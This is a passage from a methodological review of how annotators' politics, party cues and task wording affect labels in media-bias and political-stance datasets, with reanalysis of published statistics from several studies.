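One sentence, for example, pictures the politician Arlen Specter "comfortably ensconced as a Democrat in name only". The researchers paraphrased this more neutrally, writing that Specter would have no incentive to side more often with Democrats. Both versions make the same political point, so annotators were judging wording more than position.

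The workers also reported their 2008 presidential vote and their political leanings on social and on economic issues. Five workers judged each sentence, and 258 workers made 5,205 judgements in total. About 55% of the judgements were "no bias", 12.5% were liberal bias, 14.9% were conservative bias, and 17.9% were bias without a clear direction.

Yano and colleagues then compared workers who were liberal on both kinds of issue, moderate on both, or conservative on both. Moderates saw less bias than partisans did. Conservatives were much more likely than the others to call a sentence biased, whether the bias was liberal or conservative. Liberals reported conservative bias twice as often as liberal bias.

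When the researchers read the first 200 tasks, they found that workers differed over how strong a bias was or whether they could name its direction, but very rarely named opposite directions. The absolute version of the hostile media effect, in which each camp thinks the same coverage favours the other, therefore seems rare in isolated sentences. The disagreement was mostly about whether there was enough bias to report, which determines whether a worker labels a sentence neutral.

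Yano and colleagues caution that the finding about conservatives rests on only 608 judgements from 48 workers. That averages about 13 judgements each, but only 50 of all 258 workers completed more than ten tasks, so a handful of busy workers probably supplied most of the 608. If a few of them happened to be strict, conservatives as a group would look strict. The paper reports no significance test for the comparison.

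The three groups account for only 54% of the judgements. Another 11% came from workers who called themselves conservative on economic issues but declined to answer on social ones. These workers supplied almost as many judgements as the whole conservative group, so including them could have changed the result considerably. Workers also chose their own tasks, so the groups may not have read the same sentences.

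The researchers deliberately included sentences with partisan phrases, emotional words and verbs of killing, so the sample was more heated than ordinary political writing. Some workers commented that rudeness, or an unflattering fact, is not the same as bias. People who count rudeness as bias will find more bias on both sides, so a difference in how workers treated rudeness could explain the conservatives' labels without any partisan motive.

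### Whether the annotator agrees with the statement

Hube and colleagues' 2018 design, described in the last section, compares labels with annotators' opinions on each topic instead of their ideology. One test statement describes abortion as the murder of a baby, and the researchers expected people who want abortion to be illegal to label the statement neutral more often than others would.

The same researchers published a full study in 2019, which confirmed the expectation, according to Gemalmaz and Yin's *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2021). Workers who had to label statements as neutral or opinionated were more likely to choose "neutral" when a statement matched their own view. The abstract of Hube's doctoral thesis (2020), reproduced in *Promotionen*, a list of theses from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, attributes the biased labelling to workers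 with extreme opinions on a topic. According to the abstract, their behaviour affected the resulting gold labels, so combining several workers' answers did not remove the problem. Neither account gives an effect size.

In 2018 the researchers proposed three remedies: balancing judgements across workers with different opinions, making workers aware of their biases, and giving less weight to strongly biased workers. The thesis covers awareness and adds an approach based on social projection, the tendency to assume that other people think as you do. A task can use this tendency by asking workers how most other people would label a statement. Gemalmaz and Yin report that raising awareness reduced the bias, again without giving a figure.

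Gemalmaz and Yin also ran a related experiment, with a much weaker result. They asked 110 American workers to sort 12 statements about gun control into "factual", "opinion" or "I don't know", ignoring whether each statement was accurate and whether they agreed with it. Another 47 workers decided which side of the gun debate would be more likely to use each statement. Gemalmaz and Yin chose the sorting task because a 2018 survey by Mitchell and colleagues had found that American adults more often called a statement factual when it appealed to their own political side, whether it was a fact or an opinion.

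Each worker received a score based on their mistakes. Calling a liberal opinion factual, or a conservative fact an opinion, raised the score, and the opposite mistakes lowered it. If workers favoured their own side, conservatives would have lower scores. The correlation between conservatism and the score was −0.086 (p = 0.374), so ideology accounted for less than 1% of the variation in scores. Some narrower analyses gave stronger correlations, such as −0.255 (p = 0.007), but even that accounts for only 6.5% of the variation.

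The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because each worker judged only 12 statements, about three of each of the four types. The answer key is also debatable. It labels "Gun bans alleviate intimate partner homicide" as factual and "Easy usage of the guns increases firearm related deaths" as opinion. Both are claims about cause and effect that evidence could settle, so a worker who called the second one factual hadn't obviously made a mistake. An arbitrary key makes it harder to find a political pattern in the errors.

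Expert annotators can have a similar problem. For the news dataset in *In Plain Sight* (2019), annotators read three outlets' articles about the same event without knowing which outlet published each one. They marked passages that tended to affect a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups in the story. Sometimes they marked policies they disagreed with as negative bias. A liberal annotator, for instance, might treat the mere mention of a politician's support for an anti-abortion law as bias against that politician.

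This mistake is unusual because the annotator thinks the article makes the conservative politician look bad, whereas a liberal with a hostile view of the media would complain that it flatters the politician. Both would label a plain report of an opponent's position as biased. The paper gives no count of such mistakes, and the dataset had only two annotators, so this observation describes how the error happens but is weak evidence of how often it does.

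### Ratings of mainstream news

*MBIC* covers news reporting, where bias is usually subtler than in openly partisan blog posts and debating points, and it has far more annotators. The researchers collected 1,700 sentences on 14 topics from eight news outlets, including HuffPost, Reuters and Breitbart, which they chose to cover the American political spectrum. The annotators were 784 Mechanical Turk workers, with ten judging each sentence.

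The instructions explained media bias with examples and asked workers to set aside their personal preferences. Anyone who failed a control question had to reread the instructions. Workers then highlighted the words that induced bias, marked the whole sentence "biased" or "impartial", and said whether it was opinionated, factual or a mixture.

Even with this preparation, the workers agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Fleiss' kappa for the biased-or-impartial question was 0.21, and 149 sentences (9%) had no majority answer. As mentioned in the last section, workers with similar politics agreed more, and this was clearest among liberals. This suggests that politics contributed to the disagreement, but it doesn't show how. Liberals might agree because they are all lenient towards liberal sentences, or because they have similar ideas of what counts as biased wording.

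Liberals also had the most votes. *Automated identification of bias inducing words in news articles* (Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues, 2021) gives the shares as 44.3% liberal, 29.1% centre and 26.7% conservative. A sentence needed more than half of its ten votes to receive a label. If workers were assigned at random, a reading shared by all conservatives and no one else would win about 3% of the time. A reading shared by all liberals and no one else would win about 25% of the time.

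Two features of the design affect what the data can show about politics. First, workers received a small bonus for each highlighted word that at least one other person had also highlighted, and a small penalty for each word that nobody else had. The researchers wanted to encourage careful reading, but the payments also rewarded guessing what others would notice. Because workers highlighted words just before judging each sentence, this could have made the two political sides' judgments more alike. Second, the researchers hand-picked most of the sentences because they seemed to contain bias, so the data are better for studying who overlooks slanted language than who sees bias in plain reporting.

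The release includes each annotator's background, so other researchers can look for interpretations that a majority vote would hide. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) uses the dataset, including the annotators' political leaning, age and education, to search for groups of annotators who share a perspective.

#### Dutch newspaper readers

For *DpgMedia2019*, subscribers to 11 Dutch newspapers rated whole articles they had read in the previous day's print edition. They rated how biased ("bevooroordeeld") each article was on a five-point scale from "unbiased" to "extremely biased", or chose "not possible to decide". *DpgMedia2019* defined a biased article as one that is for or against a person or group. That definition is closer to stance than to slanted wording, so these ratings may be more relevant to stance datasets than those in *MBIC*.

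The researchers suspected that annotators' politics would skew the ratings and considered correcting for it. They charted the ratings by political leaning, saw no significant difference between the groups, and kept the raw ratings. The last section mentioned the "extreme-right" group's lower ratings, but that group made up only 0.14% of the annotators (about five of the 3,610 whose leaning was known), which is too few to interpret.

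The similarity between the larger groups is weak evidence that politics doesn't matter, because readers judged articles from their own newspaper. On a scale from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right), subscribers to *de Volkskrant* averaged −0.64 and subscribers to *Algemeen Dagblad* averaged 0.03, so left-leaning and right-leaning readers tended to rate different articles. If people subscribe to a paper they find fair, both groups will report little bias even if they would disagree sharply about the same article. The ratings were also noisy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14 that rose to 0.18 after the researchers removed unreliable annotators and articles.

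Readers who saw a political direction described it as "left" or "progressive" much more often than "right" or "conservative" (13.4% of answers against 5.5%), although nearly half of the readers leaned left themselves. The researchers took this to mean that left-leaning readers could recognise partisanship on their own side, which would be evidence against leniency towards that side. But more than half of the articles in the final dataset came from the three newspapers with the most left-leaning subscribers. Those articles may lean left often enough to produce these answers even if left-leaning readers overlook the slant in many of them.

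### Leniency, contrast or a readiness to see bias

Partisan differences in these labels could have three explanations. Partisans may excuse bias on their own side (leniency), exaggerate it on the other side (contrast), or be readier to see bias in general. The third explanation corresponds to the narrow cutpoints in the last section's models. The table shows how each would shift a partisan's labels if moderates called half of each side's sentences neutral. The ten-point shifts are only for illustration.

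| Explanation | Own side's sentences called neutral | Other side's sentences called neutral | Total bias reported, compared with moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 60% | 50% | Less |
| Contrast | 50% | 40% | More |
| Readiness to see bias | 40% | 40% | More |

The conservatives' labels in the blog data are consistent with a general readiness to see bias. If conservatives had only been lenient toward their own side, they would have reported less conservative bias than moderates did, but they reported more. Leniency also can't explain why partisans in general saw more bias than moderates, because it only reduces the number of bias labels. It could still operate alongside one of the other two explanations.

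Moderates may be a poor baseline, however. In the gun-control experiment, the 11 politically neutral workers answered "I don't know" for 16.7% of the statements, compared with 6.0% for liberals and 8.7% for conservatives. Workers in the blog task could say they were unsure of the direction of a bias, but not that they were unsure whether there was any bias. If unsure moderates chose "no bias", partisans would look readier to see bias than they are.

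Liberals in the blog data show a different pattern. They named conservative bias twice as often as liberal bias, and a general readiness to see bias would not by itself produce that ratio. The overall figures also make it less likely that the conservative sentences were more biased. Liberals supplied a fifth of the judgements. If they named a political direction as often as other workers did, in 27.4% of judgements, then the other workers named conservative bias in about 14.0% of their judgements and liberal bias in about 13.4%. Assuming a somewhat higher or lower rate for liberals barely changes this nearly even split. The liberals' ratio therefore probably reflects how they read the sentences, unless they happened to choose more slanted conservative ones. Both leniency and contrast would produce such a ratio.

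Hube and colleagues found in 2019 that people who agree with a statement call it neutral more often than people who disagree. This could also reflect either leniency or contrast, since both produce a ten-point gap in the table. A general readiness to see bias would produce no gap, so it can't explain the finding. It also barely affects the score that Gemalmaz and Yin used, because the score subtracts mistakes about one side's statements from mistakes about the other's. Their near-zero correlation is therefore evidence against strong leniency or contrast in that task, but the groups could still have different thresholds for "opinion".

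The example of the liberal annotator who sees bias in the detail that a politician supports an anti-abortion law fits contrast best, because the annotator doesn't label a plain report of an opponent's position as neutral. The Dutch ratings don't show which of the three explanations is right, because the groups read different articles and the comparison pools articles from every side. The agreement figures in *MBIC* don't show this either, because a group can agree closely under any of the three.

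The individual labels in *MBIC* could support a better comparison, because the annotators include centrists and each sentence comes from an outlet with a known leaning. A researcher could calculate how often liberals, centrists and conservatives call sentences from HuffPost or Fox News impartial, and fill in the table with real numbers. There are about 347 liberals and 209 conservatives. If individuals' rates of choosing "impartial" have a standard deviation of 15 points, as the last section assumed for "neutral", a researcher could reliably detect a gap of about four percentage points between these two groups.

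## Datasets in which people judged what stance a text takes

Stance annotators decide which position a writer holds, whether or not the wording is fair. Two American text datasets, one about global warming and one of political Reddit posts, record their annotators' politics. A third project collected the same information for American images and Dutch texts. Annotators' politics made some difference in all three, but in the two American text datasets the difference was small compared with the overall disagreement among annotators.

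### Climate opinions without their speakers

Luo and colleagues built the Global Warming Stance Dataset from 56,000 articles by 63 American news sources, including *The New York Times* and Breitbart. They used software to find sentences that attribute an opinion to someone, and then extracted the opinion. From "Scientists believe that climate change requires immediate action", annotators would see only "Climate change requires immediate action."

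The researchers chose 2,050 of these opinions, roughly balanced across outlets, and collected eight labels for each. Of the 398 Mechanical Turk annotators, about 46% were Democrats, 21% Republicans and 29% independents. After six practice items, each person labelled 30 to 50 opinions according to whether the writer agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the statement "Climate change/global warming is a serious concern".

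The instructions, adapted from those of Mohammad and colleagues, allowed annotators to infer a stance from indirect signs, such as support for a person on one side of the debate. They told annotators to choose "neutral" if they could not tell whether the writer supported the statement. The label therefore covers both writers who have no view and writers whose view doesn't show.

Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 over five rounds of annotation. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, which means that one annotator saw a stance where another chose "neutral". Direct clashes between "agree" and "disagree" were much less common. Some sentences drew all three labels, including these two:

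- "The global warming debate is over."
- "Global warming would open stretches of the Arctic Ocean to shipping and drilling."

An environmentalist could use the first sentence to mean that the science is settled, and a sceptic could use it to mean that the alarm has been discredited. The second could be a warning about industry in the Arctic, a welcome for new trade routes or a plain forecast. Both resemble what van der Velden and colleagues call underspecified statements, and disagreement about them is valid. The researchers added to the ambiguity by removing the speaker's name, which would often have shown which meaning was intended. Removing it also left partisans with little to react to except the words.

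### How far party shifted the climate labels

Luo and colleagues expected people who doubt global warming to be more likely to read a sentence as exaggerating the threat, and so to label more sentences as expressing serious concern. For example, a sceptic might read the Arctic sentence as alarmism and mark it "agree", while someone else reads it as a forecast and marks it "neutral". This is the contrast explanation from earlier sections.

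The labels shifted in that direction. The Republican ratio of 1.05 has a standard deviation of 0.016, so it is about three standard deviations above 1 (no effect) and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The ratio in the appendix compares "agree" with "neutral". If other annotators gave 100 "agree" labels for every 100 "neutral" ones, Republicans would give about 105. The results for "neutral" against "disagree" were broadly similar. One way to estimate the effect on a whole set of labels is to assume that other annotators use the three labels in the same proportions as the dataset's final labels, and to apply the 1.05 ratio to both comparisons.

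| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other annotators (assumed) | 37.9% | 42.6% | 19.5% |
| Republicans | 39.4% | 42.2% | 18.4% |

Out of 1,000 labels, Republicans would give about 15 more "agree" labels, 11 fewer "disagree" labels and 4 fewer "neutral" ones. The number of "neutral" labels hardly changes because almost as many labels shift from "disagree" to "neutral" as from "neutral" to "agree". The paper's main text describes the ratio more simply, as Republicans being 1.05 times as likely to choose "agree", which would mean 19 more "agree" labels in 1,000 instead of 15.

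The small change in "neutral" is partly built into the method, because the researchers' ordinal model gives everyone the same neutral region.

Democrats leaned the other way. Their estimate rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.98, as other traits were added to the model. Half of that change came from adding a separate term for Republicans, and half from adding gender. With the Republican term, Democrats are compared mostly with independents instead of with everyone else, including Republicans, whose labels lean the opposite way. In the model with all the traits, the ratio of the Republican estimate to the Democratic one is about 1.07 (1.05 ÷ 0.98), or roughly two more "agree" labels in 100 from Republicans than from Democrats.

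The direction of the effect fits the researchers' hypothesis, but leniency would also produce it. Republicans who regard a sceptical claim as fact will mark it "neutral" where others mark "disagree", which also moves their labels towards "agree". Contrast should appear mainly in sentences that express concern, and leniency mainly in sentences that express doubt. A single shift per annotator can't distinguish the two because it averages over both kinds of sentence.

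Party is also only an indirect test of the hypothesis, which was about people who doubt global warming. The researchers asked annotators for their own views on it, but the models they report use party, age, gender and education. Some Republicans worry about the climate, which probably lowers the estimated effect of party, so the effect of scepticism itself could be larger.

Even so, party probably explains only a small part of the disagreement. To estimate how well people perform the task, Luo and colleagues repeatedly set aside a tenth of the annotators and compared their labels with those inferred from everyone else's. The more reliable annotators matched the inferred label 71% of the time on average, so about 29 in 100 of their labels differed from it. The estimated party effect changes only one or two labels in 100.

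### Guessing which writer is on the left

Shen and Rosé asked annotators to judge a writer's political side instead of a position on one issue. They collected posts written between May and September 2019 on 24 political Reddit forums, 12 on the left and 12 on the right. Annotators saw two posts about the same subject and chose the one more likely to come from a left-leaning (or right-leaning) writer. The researchers matched the posts for context so that annotators would not compare, for example, an argument about Joe Biden's health plan with a joke about his age.

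The instructions suggested three kinds of clue:

- the writer's attitude, such as trust in Bernie Sanders
- words that place the writer outside a group, such as "the Dems"
- insider jargon, such as "GEOTUS", a nickname that Trump supporters use for him

Each person judged 18 pairs, plus eight easier ones that tested basic knowledge of American politics. The researchers excluded 22 people who scored below 75% on the test pairs, which left 158 annotators and 630 pairs. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.73 on the test pairs, where the posts expressed more explicit or extreme attitudes, but only 0.39 on the others.

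The table shows agreement within each political group and how well a classifier built on BERT, a 2018 language model, matched each group's majority answers. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and balances missed cases against false alarms. Guessing would score about 50 on this task. The last column gives the classifier's score on labels the researchers derived from the forums each writer used.

| Annotators | Number | Alpha | F1, group's answers | F1, forum-based labels |
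|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 89 | 0.427 | 60.1 | 68.6 |
| Right | 43 | 0.372 | 53.4 | 66.0 |
| Centre | 26 | 0.325 | 52.6 | 63.8 |
| Everyone | 158 | 0.388 | 56.8 | 69.3 |

Left-leaning annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than the whole pool did, and right-leaning annotators agreed slightly less. If ideology were the main source of disagreement, people with similar politics should agree much more than the pool. Reddit users unfamiliar with the site's political forums had an alpha of 0.430, about the same as left-leaning annotators, although that group has no obvious political leaning.

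Agreement was lowest among centrists, people who rarely followed political news (0.336) and people who did not use Reddit (0.359). Shen and Rosé suggest that people familiar with political discussion on Reddit interpret texts more consistently. This fits the role of political knowledge described in the first section, since someone who has never seen "GEOTUS" can't use it as a clue.

The left and right majorities differed on 28% of pairs, the highest figure for any two groups. Groups with different news habits differed on 23%. If that is a fair baseline for noise, politics added about five mismatches per 100 pairs. This estimate is crude because the groups differ in size and news habits may themselves have an effect.

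The mismatches were most common for prominent subjects strongly linked to one party, such as Joe Biden, Nancy Pelosi, the Republican Party and liberalism. Shen and Rosé looked for words in the posts that set the mismatched pairs apart, and found that annotators were reluctant to attribute abuse of an opponent to someone who shared their own politics. For example, right-leaning annotators were less likely than left-leaning ones to think that a post calling Biden a "pedophile" came from the right.

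The researchers tentatively attribute this to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself, or in this case one's own side, look good. Another possibility is that right-leaning annotators know more people on the right and regard such posts as unrepresentative. In either case, the reluctance concerns who wrote the post. If the question had been about the writer's stance towards Biden, both groups would almost certainly have answered "against". The finding therefore raises more concern about datasets that label texts "left" or "right" than about those that label stance towards a named target.

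The classifier matched the answers of left-leaning people better than those of the other political groups. This could mean that its labels reflect a left-leaning view of politics, but group size may explain part of the difference, because larger groups have more stable majority answers. An average pair had at most about 2.8 answers from left-leaning people, twice as many as from the right, and 0.8 from the centre. The classifier also matched the answers of news followers and Reddit users better than those of the smaller groups who didn't follow the news or use Reddit.

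However, group size can't be the whole explanation. The majority vote of all 158 annotators was based on the most answers, yet the classifier matched it less well (56.8) than it matched the majority vote of the left-leaning annotators. The classifier also still matched the left better than the right (63.0 versus 56.5) on the 459 pairs where at least 75% of annotators had agreed. Something about the left-leaning annotators' answers may have been easier for the classifier to learn, but it isn't clear from the scores what that was.

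For every group, the classifier matched the forum-based labels better than it matched the human answers. This doesn't make the forum-based labels more correct, because they are only a rough guide to a writer's politics. A classifier can learn how people in left-wing and right-wing forums tend to write without learning how readers perceive them.

### Politics compared with gender and other traits

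An affiliation effect is easier to interpret when compared with the effects of traits that have no direct connection with politics. In the global warming dataset, women were 1.04 times as likely as others to answer "agree" (standard deviation 0.011), almost the same as the Republican ratio. The difference persisted after the researchers added party, age and education to the model. They advise caution because women made up only 37% of the annotators, but anyone worried about party in this dataset would have nearly as much reason to worry about gender.

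In *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue*, Webb Williams, Casas, Aslett and Wilkerson compared annotators' traits across a wider range of tasks and found significant differences by both gender and political identity in the American images and the Dutch texts. Casas and Williams explained the motive for such a comparison in an earlier outline, *Labeler Characteristics Bias* (2022). Researchers often check how well their annotators agree and use the labels if agreement is satisfactory. Casas and Williams write that training may reduce differences linked to gender or ideology in some tasks but work less well in others.

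The American part of the data contains 7,543 images on subjects such as immigration, guns, climate and racial justice. Sirotkina (2026) reuses the data in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* and reports that Mechanical Turk workers gave about 19,800 ratings of the images for specific emotions. Sirotkina also reports that estimates of how images relate to protest mobilisation changed depending on whether the labels came from Democrats or Republicans, and on whether they came from men or women.

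In a dataset this large, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If half of the 19,800 ratings came from each party, about half of all ratings reported a particular emotion, and the ratings were independent, a gap of 1.4 percentage points between the parties would be significant at the 5% level. Most images had only one to three ratings, so the data are better for comparing the two groups' average ratings than for finding the images that divide them.

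Sirotkina's own data are better suited to that second purpose. In four surveys, 5,575 American adults rated 1,264 political images on a seven-point scale of attitude, and a typical image received about 65 ratings. To test whether the gap between two groups' ratings was a stable feature of an image, Sirotkina randomly split each group's raters in half and calculated the gap in each half. The two sets of gaps correlated at 0.74 for Democrats and Republicans, but only 0.27 for younger and older people and 0.20 for women and men. The correlation for age was low partly because some images had only seven to ten raters in each age group.

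Party therefore predicted reactions to particular images much more reliably than gender did, whereas in the global warming dataset the two traits had similar effects on the labels. The most likely reason is that the studies asked different questions. Sirotkina asked people for their own attitudes, which differ by party. Luo and colleagues asked people to identify someone else's position, and a Democrat and a Republican can agree that a writer is worried about the climate while disagreeing about whether the worry is justified. A large partisan gap in emotional reactions or approval is therefore poor evidence for an equally large gap in stance labels.

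The strength of people's partisanship also mattered in Sirotkina's study. A classifier predicted, from each image alone, which of two groups would rate it more favourably. For strong Democrats and Republicans, it was right for 81% of the images the Democrats preferred and 74% of those the Republicans preferred. For moderate Democrats and Republicans, the figures were 57% and 55%, not much better than guessing. Smaller groups make prediction harder, so the comparison isn't exact. But if stance labels follow the same pattern, an average over everyone who reports a party will understate the difference between committed partisans. Two annotator pools with the same share of Republicans could also then produce different labels.

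### What these labels can reveal about neutrality

The three projects measured the political difference in different units, and only the global warming dataset had a neutral stance label.

| Work | What annotators judged | Neutral stance label | Political difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Whether a writer considers global warming a serious concern | Yes, for an unclear stance | About 2 more "agree" labels in 100 from Republicans than from Democrats |
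| Shen and Rosé | Which of two posts comes from the left or right | None | Majorities differed on 28% of pairs, compared with 23% for groups with different news habits |
| *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (American images) | Emotions | None | Significant, as was the difference by gender |

The emotion ratings can show that partisans react differently to the same picture, but not which pictures they would say take a side. Someone can feel angry at a photograph of a border fence and still consider it neutral.

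Shen and Rosé's forced choice also hides neutral judgments. An annotator who sees no political slant in either post still has to choose one, and that guess looks the same as a confident answer. The question implies that one writer is further to the left, which encourages people to look for a slant in bland posts. The design can test whether readers' politics affects which side they think a text comes from, but not whether it affects if they think the text takes a side at all. Labels in an ordinary stance dataset depend on both judgments.

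The individual labels that Luo and colleagues released could support a more direct test if analysts can link them to each annotator's party. Analysts could then compare how often Republicans and Democrats chose "neutral", separately for sentences that lean towards concern and sentences that lean towards doubt. This separation would help them distinguish whether annotators from one party consider a narrower range of sentences neutral or read the sentences in a partisan way.

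The test would need a measure of each sentence's lean that doesn't come from the same annotators' labels. The outlet's politics could serve as a rough measure, since annotators were more likely to label sentences from left-leaning media "agree". But it would often be inaccurate for individual sentences, because outlets also quote their opponents.

The pool contained about 184 Democrats and 84 Republicans. If individuals' rates of choosing "neutral" have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as assumed earlier, comparing the two groups could reliably detect a gap of about 5.5 points. A gap of that size could exist in these data without having affected the published ratios, which imply a shift in "neutral" of less than one point.

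## Experiments that vary the statement, the party name or the question

In the labelled datasets, the effect of an annotator's politics is hard to separate from the effects of the texts they read and the wording of the task. Experiments can separate these effects by randomly assigning people to one of two versions of a statement or of the instructions. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in age, education and politics, so a difference in their labels that is too large for chance must come from the version they saw.

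Researchers can't randomly assign party affiliation, however, so an experiment can only show whether a change to the text or the task widens or narrows the gap between parties. Suppose Democrats mark 30% of a set of statements neutral and Republicans mark 20% when they can see which party is speaking, but 26% and 24% when they can't. Showing the party name then accounts for eight points of the ten-point gap. Any explanation of why the two groups react differently to the name, such as loyalty, age or the news they follow, would still rest on correlation.

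### Clear and vague statements in two countries

Van der Velden and colleagues ran the same experiment on about 2,000 people in the Netherlands in May 2022 and another 2,000 in the United States in January 2023. Both samples were opt-in panels. Each statement had a specified version, which gives a direction, and an underspecified one. Respondents saw one version or the other, with either the party's name or an "X" as the speaker. These are the American statements:

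| Speaker | Specified | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans or X | Immigration should be made more difficult | Many immigrants are crossing our borders |
| Democrats or X | We need to put a tax on carbon emissions | Carbon emissions policy should be implemented differently |
| Democrats or X | We should implement a wealth tax for the richest Americans | The tax system should be implemented differently |
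| Republicans or X | The U.S. needs to consider military build-up in the Pacific Ocean | There should be a different military presence in the Pacific Ocean |

The Dutch set paired immigration with the PVV, nitrogen emissions with GreenLeft, taxes with the Labour Party and the European Union with Forum for Democracy. For each issue, respondents said what position the speaker took according to the sentence, choosing "in favour", "against", "no stance" or "don't know".

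The researchers scored the answers by both the strict and the lenient definitions of stance. Strict scoring accepts only "no stance" for an underspecified statement, so it shows how often people read a stance into neutral text. Lenient scoring also accepts "in favour" or "against" for three of the four underspecified statements, but not for the one about immigrants.

Respondents almost always gave the expected answer to the specified statements. They usually saw a stance in the underspecified ones, except in the sentence about immigrants when the party was hidden. The stance they saw was mostly "against", even for sentences as bland as the one about the tax system.

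Part of this over-reading may come from the question, which asks for the speaker's position without naming a target. Someone who answers "against" for "the tax system should be implemented differently" may mean that the speaker is against the present tax system, which is a fair reading of the sentence. A question about a wealth tax or higher taxes would have ruled that answer out. Most stance datasets name a target, and doing so here could remove much of what the strict rule counts as error.

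#### Distance from the party

Ideological distance made almost no difference to whether people answered correctly. Under strict scoring the coefficient was 0.002, so a respondent ten points further from the party on the left–right scale would be two percentage points more likely to be right. The coefficient was borderline statistically significant in the Dutch data, which implies a standard error of about 0.001. The top of the 95% interval would then be 0.004 per point, or four percentage points across the whole scale.

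The hypothesis was that distance from a party would make people less accurate, especially on underspecified statements. The evidence on underspecified statements is mixed. In the Netherlands, under strict scoring, the predicted share of correct answers on these statements rose from about 30% among people close to the party to about 40% among those far from it, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the United States, under lenient scoring, the share fell by about five percentage points with distance, as hypothesized. The paper's results section describes the Dutch result as supporting the hypothesis and the American result as contradicting it, but its conclusion cites the American result as support.

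These two results may be less contradictory than they look. Strict scoring gives credit for "no stance" and lenient scoring mostly gives credit for seeing a direction, so in both countries people far from the party seem to have left vague statements neutral slightly more often than its sympathisers did. Leniency and contrast would both produce the reverse. A plausible reason is that sympathisers know what their party wants and read it into the statement. But when van der Velden and colleagues analysed over-reading separately, Dutch respondents far from the party over-read more under lenient scoring. Because the direction of the effect depends on the country and the scoring rule, it is hard to draw conclusions from it.

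#### Political knowledge and hidden names

The evidence on political knowledge has the same problem. Van der Velden and colleagues expected knowledgeable people to over-read more, because they can supply the position that the sentence leaves out. They report this effect for underspecified statements in their introduction and conclusion, but they also write in the conclusion that the findings overall did not support the hypothesis. In the descriptive results, less knowledgeable Americans were more often correct than more knowledgeable ones, while the reverse was true in the Netherlands. The study also measured knowledge differently in the two countries, with six factual questions for the Dutch and three for the Americans. The hypothesis remains reasonable, but this experiment doesn't settle it.

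Hiding the party's name did not change the effect of ideological distance in either country, but that effect was already small. Hiding the name did seem to reduce over-reading in general. With the name visible, 85% of respondents read a stance into an underspecified statement, compared with 80% when it was hidden. In a related comparison, an underspecified statement lowered the chance of a correct answer by 0.45 with the name and by 0.30 without it.

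The five-point difference is probably more trustworthy than the two percentages behind it. If 30 to 40% of Dutch respondents correctly answered "no stance", no more than 70% can have over-read, so the 85% figure may come from a different scoring rule. Immigration was also an exception, as masking increased over-reading when that issue was analysed alone. At most, these results show that a party's name accounts for a small part of the stance that people see in vague text, since four fifths of respondents saw one even with the name masked.

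#### What was planned in advance

Most of the positive findings come from outside the preregistered plan, which did not include the American study, lenient scoring or the comparison of masked and named underspecified statements. Within the plan, ideological distance had a main effect near zero, and masking did not change the effect of distance or knowledge. The remaining positive finding is that, in the Dutch data, people further from the party were more often right about vague statements.

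Van der Velden and colleagues write in their abstract that ideology or knowledge "can interfere with annotators' judgment of political stances". Some of the interactions support this claim, but the main result on ideology is null, which someone who read only the abstract would not expect. The null result deserves more attention from anyone building a stance dataset because it comes from large samples in two countries.

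### Swapping the party's name

Van der Velden's respondents saw the correct party name or none, never a Republican statement attributed to Democrats, so the experiment can't show whether one party's name affects labels differently from another's. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) tested this in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*. They had ten coders each place the same 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos in categories from anti-immigration to pro-immigration. Each statement was randomly assigned the name of the Greens, the centre-left SPÖ, the centre-right ÖVP, the radical-right FPÖ or no party.

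The same words looked more favourable to immigration under the Greens' name and less favourable under the FPÖ's. The names of the two mainstream parties had no detectable effect. Coders presumably had firm expectations about where the Greens and the FPÖ stand on immigration, and weaker ones about the parties in between. (In their abstract, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer write that coders were less likely to choose the anti-immigration category for the FPÖ. The coefficients in their appendix show the opposite, so this is probably a slip.)

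The appendix by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer also makes it possible to work out what the names did to the middle category, which corresponds to a neutral label. Their model resembles the one for the climate labels, except that it uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. The cutpoints are at −1.79 and 0.02. The Greens' name moves a statement up the scale by 0.63 and the FPÖ's moves it down by 0.46. For a statement exactly halfway between the cutpoints, and the coder whom the model uses as its baseline, the probabilities are:

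| Name on the statement | Anti-immigration | Middle | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 63.6% | 18.2% |
| Greens | 6.2% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| FPÖ | 32.6% | 58.7% | 8.6% |

The Greens' name more than doubles the chance that coders give a borderline statement a pro-immigration label, but party names hardly change the total number of neutral labels. Averaged over all kinds of statements, the same model puts 24% in the middle category without a name, 22% with the Greens' name and 25% with the FPÖ's. Coders move vague statements out of the middle category to the side they expect of the party, and they move statements that go against the party's reputation into it. For example, a restrictive statement attributed to the Greens may look balanced.

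Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders use the party's name when a statement is ambiguous, such as "We stand for a clear line in policy on foreigners and asylum", which could come from almost any manifesto. The appendix gives this idea only weak support. None of the interactions between party name and ambiguity is statistically significant, and for the Greens the estimated shift is smaller for ambiguous statements than for clearly negative ones. Party names may shift coders' judgments equally for all statements. Ambiguous statements would still change label more often in many cases, because they lie closer to a cutpoint between labels.

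The experiment had only ten coders, too few to learn much from comparing them by their own politics. It is still relevant to affiliation because coders added what they knew about the party to what they read. As with political knowledge in general, this creates an affiliation effect only if partisans know or believe different things about the party.

### Showing more about the writer

*ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017) varied the information annotators saw about a tweet's writer, such as the writer's party. It used 562 tweets from the 2016 American presidential campaign, all by registered Democrats or Republicans. Mechanical Turk workers decided whether the writer supported or opposed Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. The middle of the scale covered neutral writers, irrelevant tweets and "I don't know".

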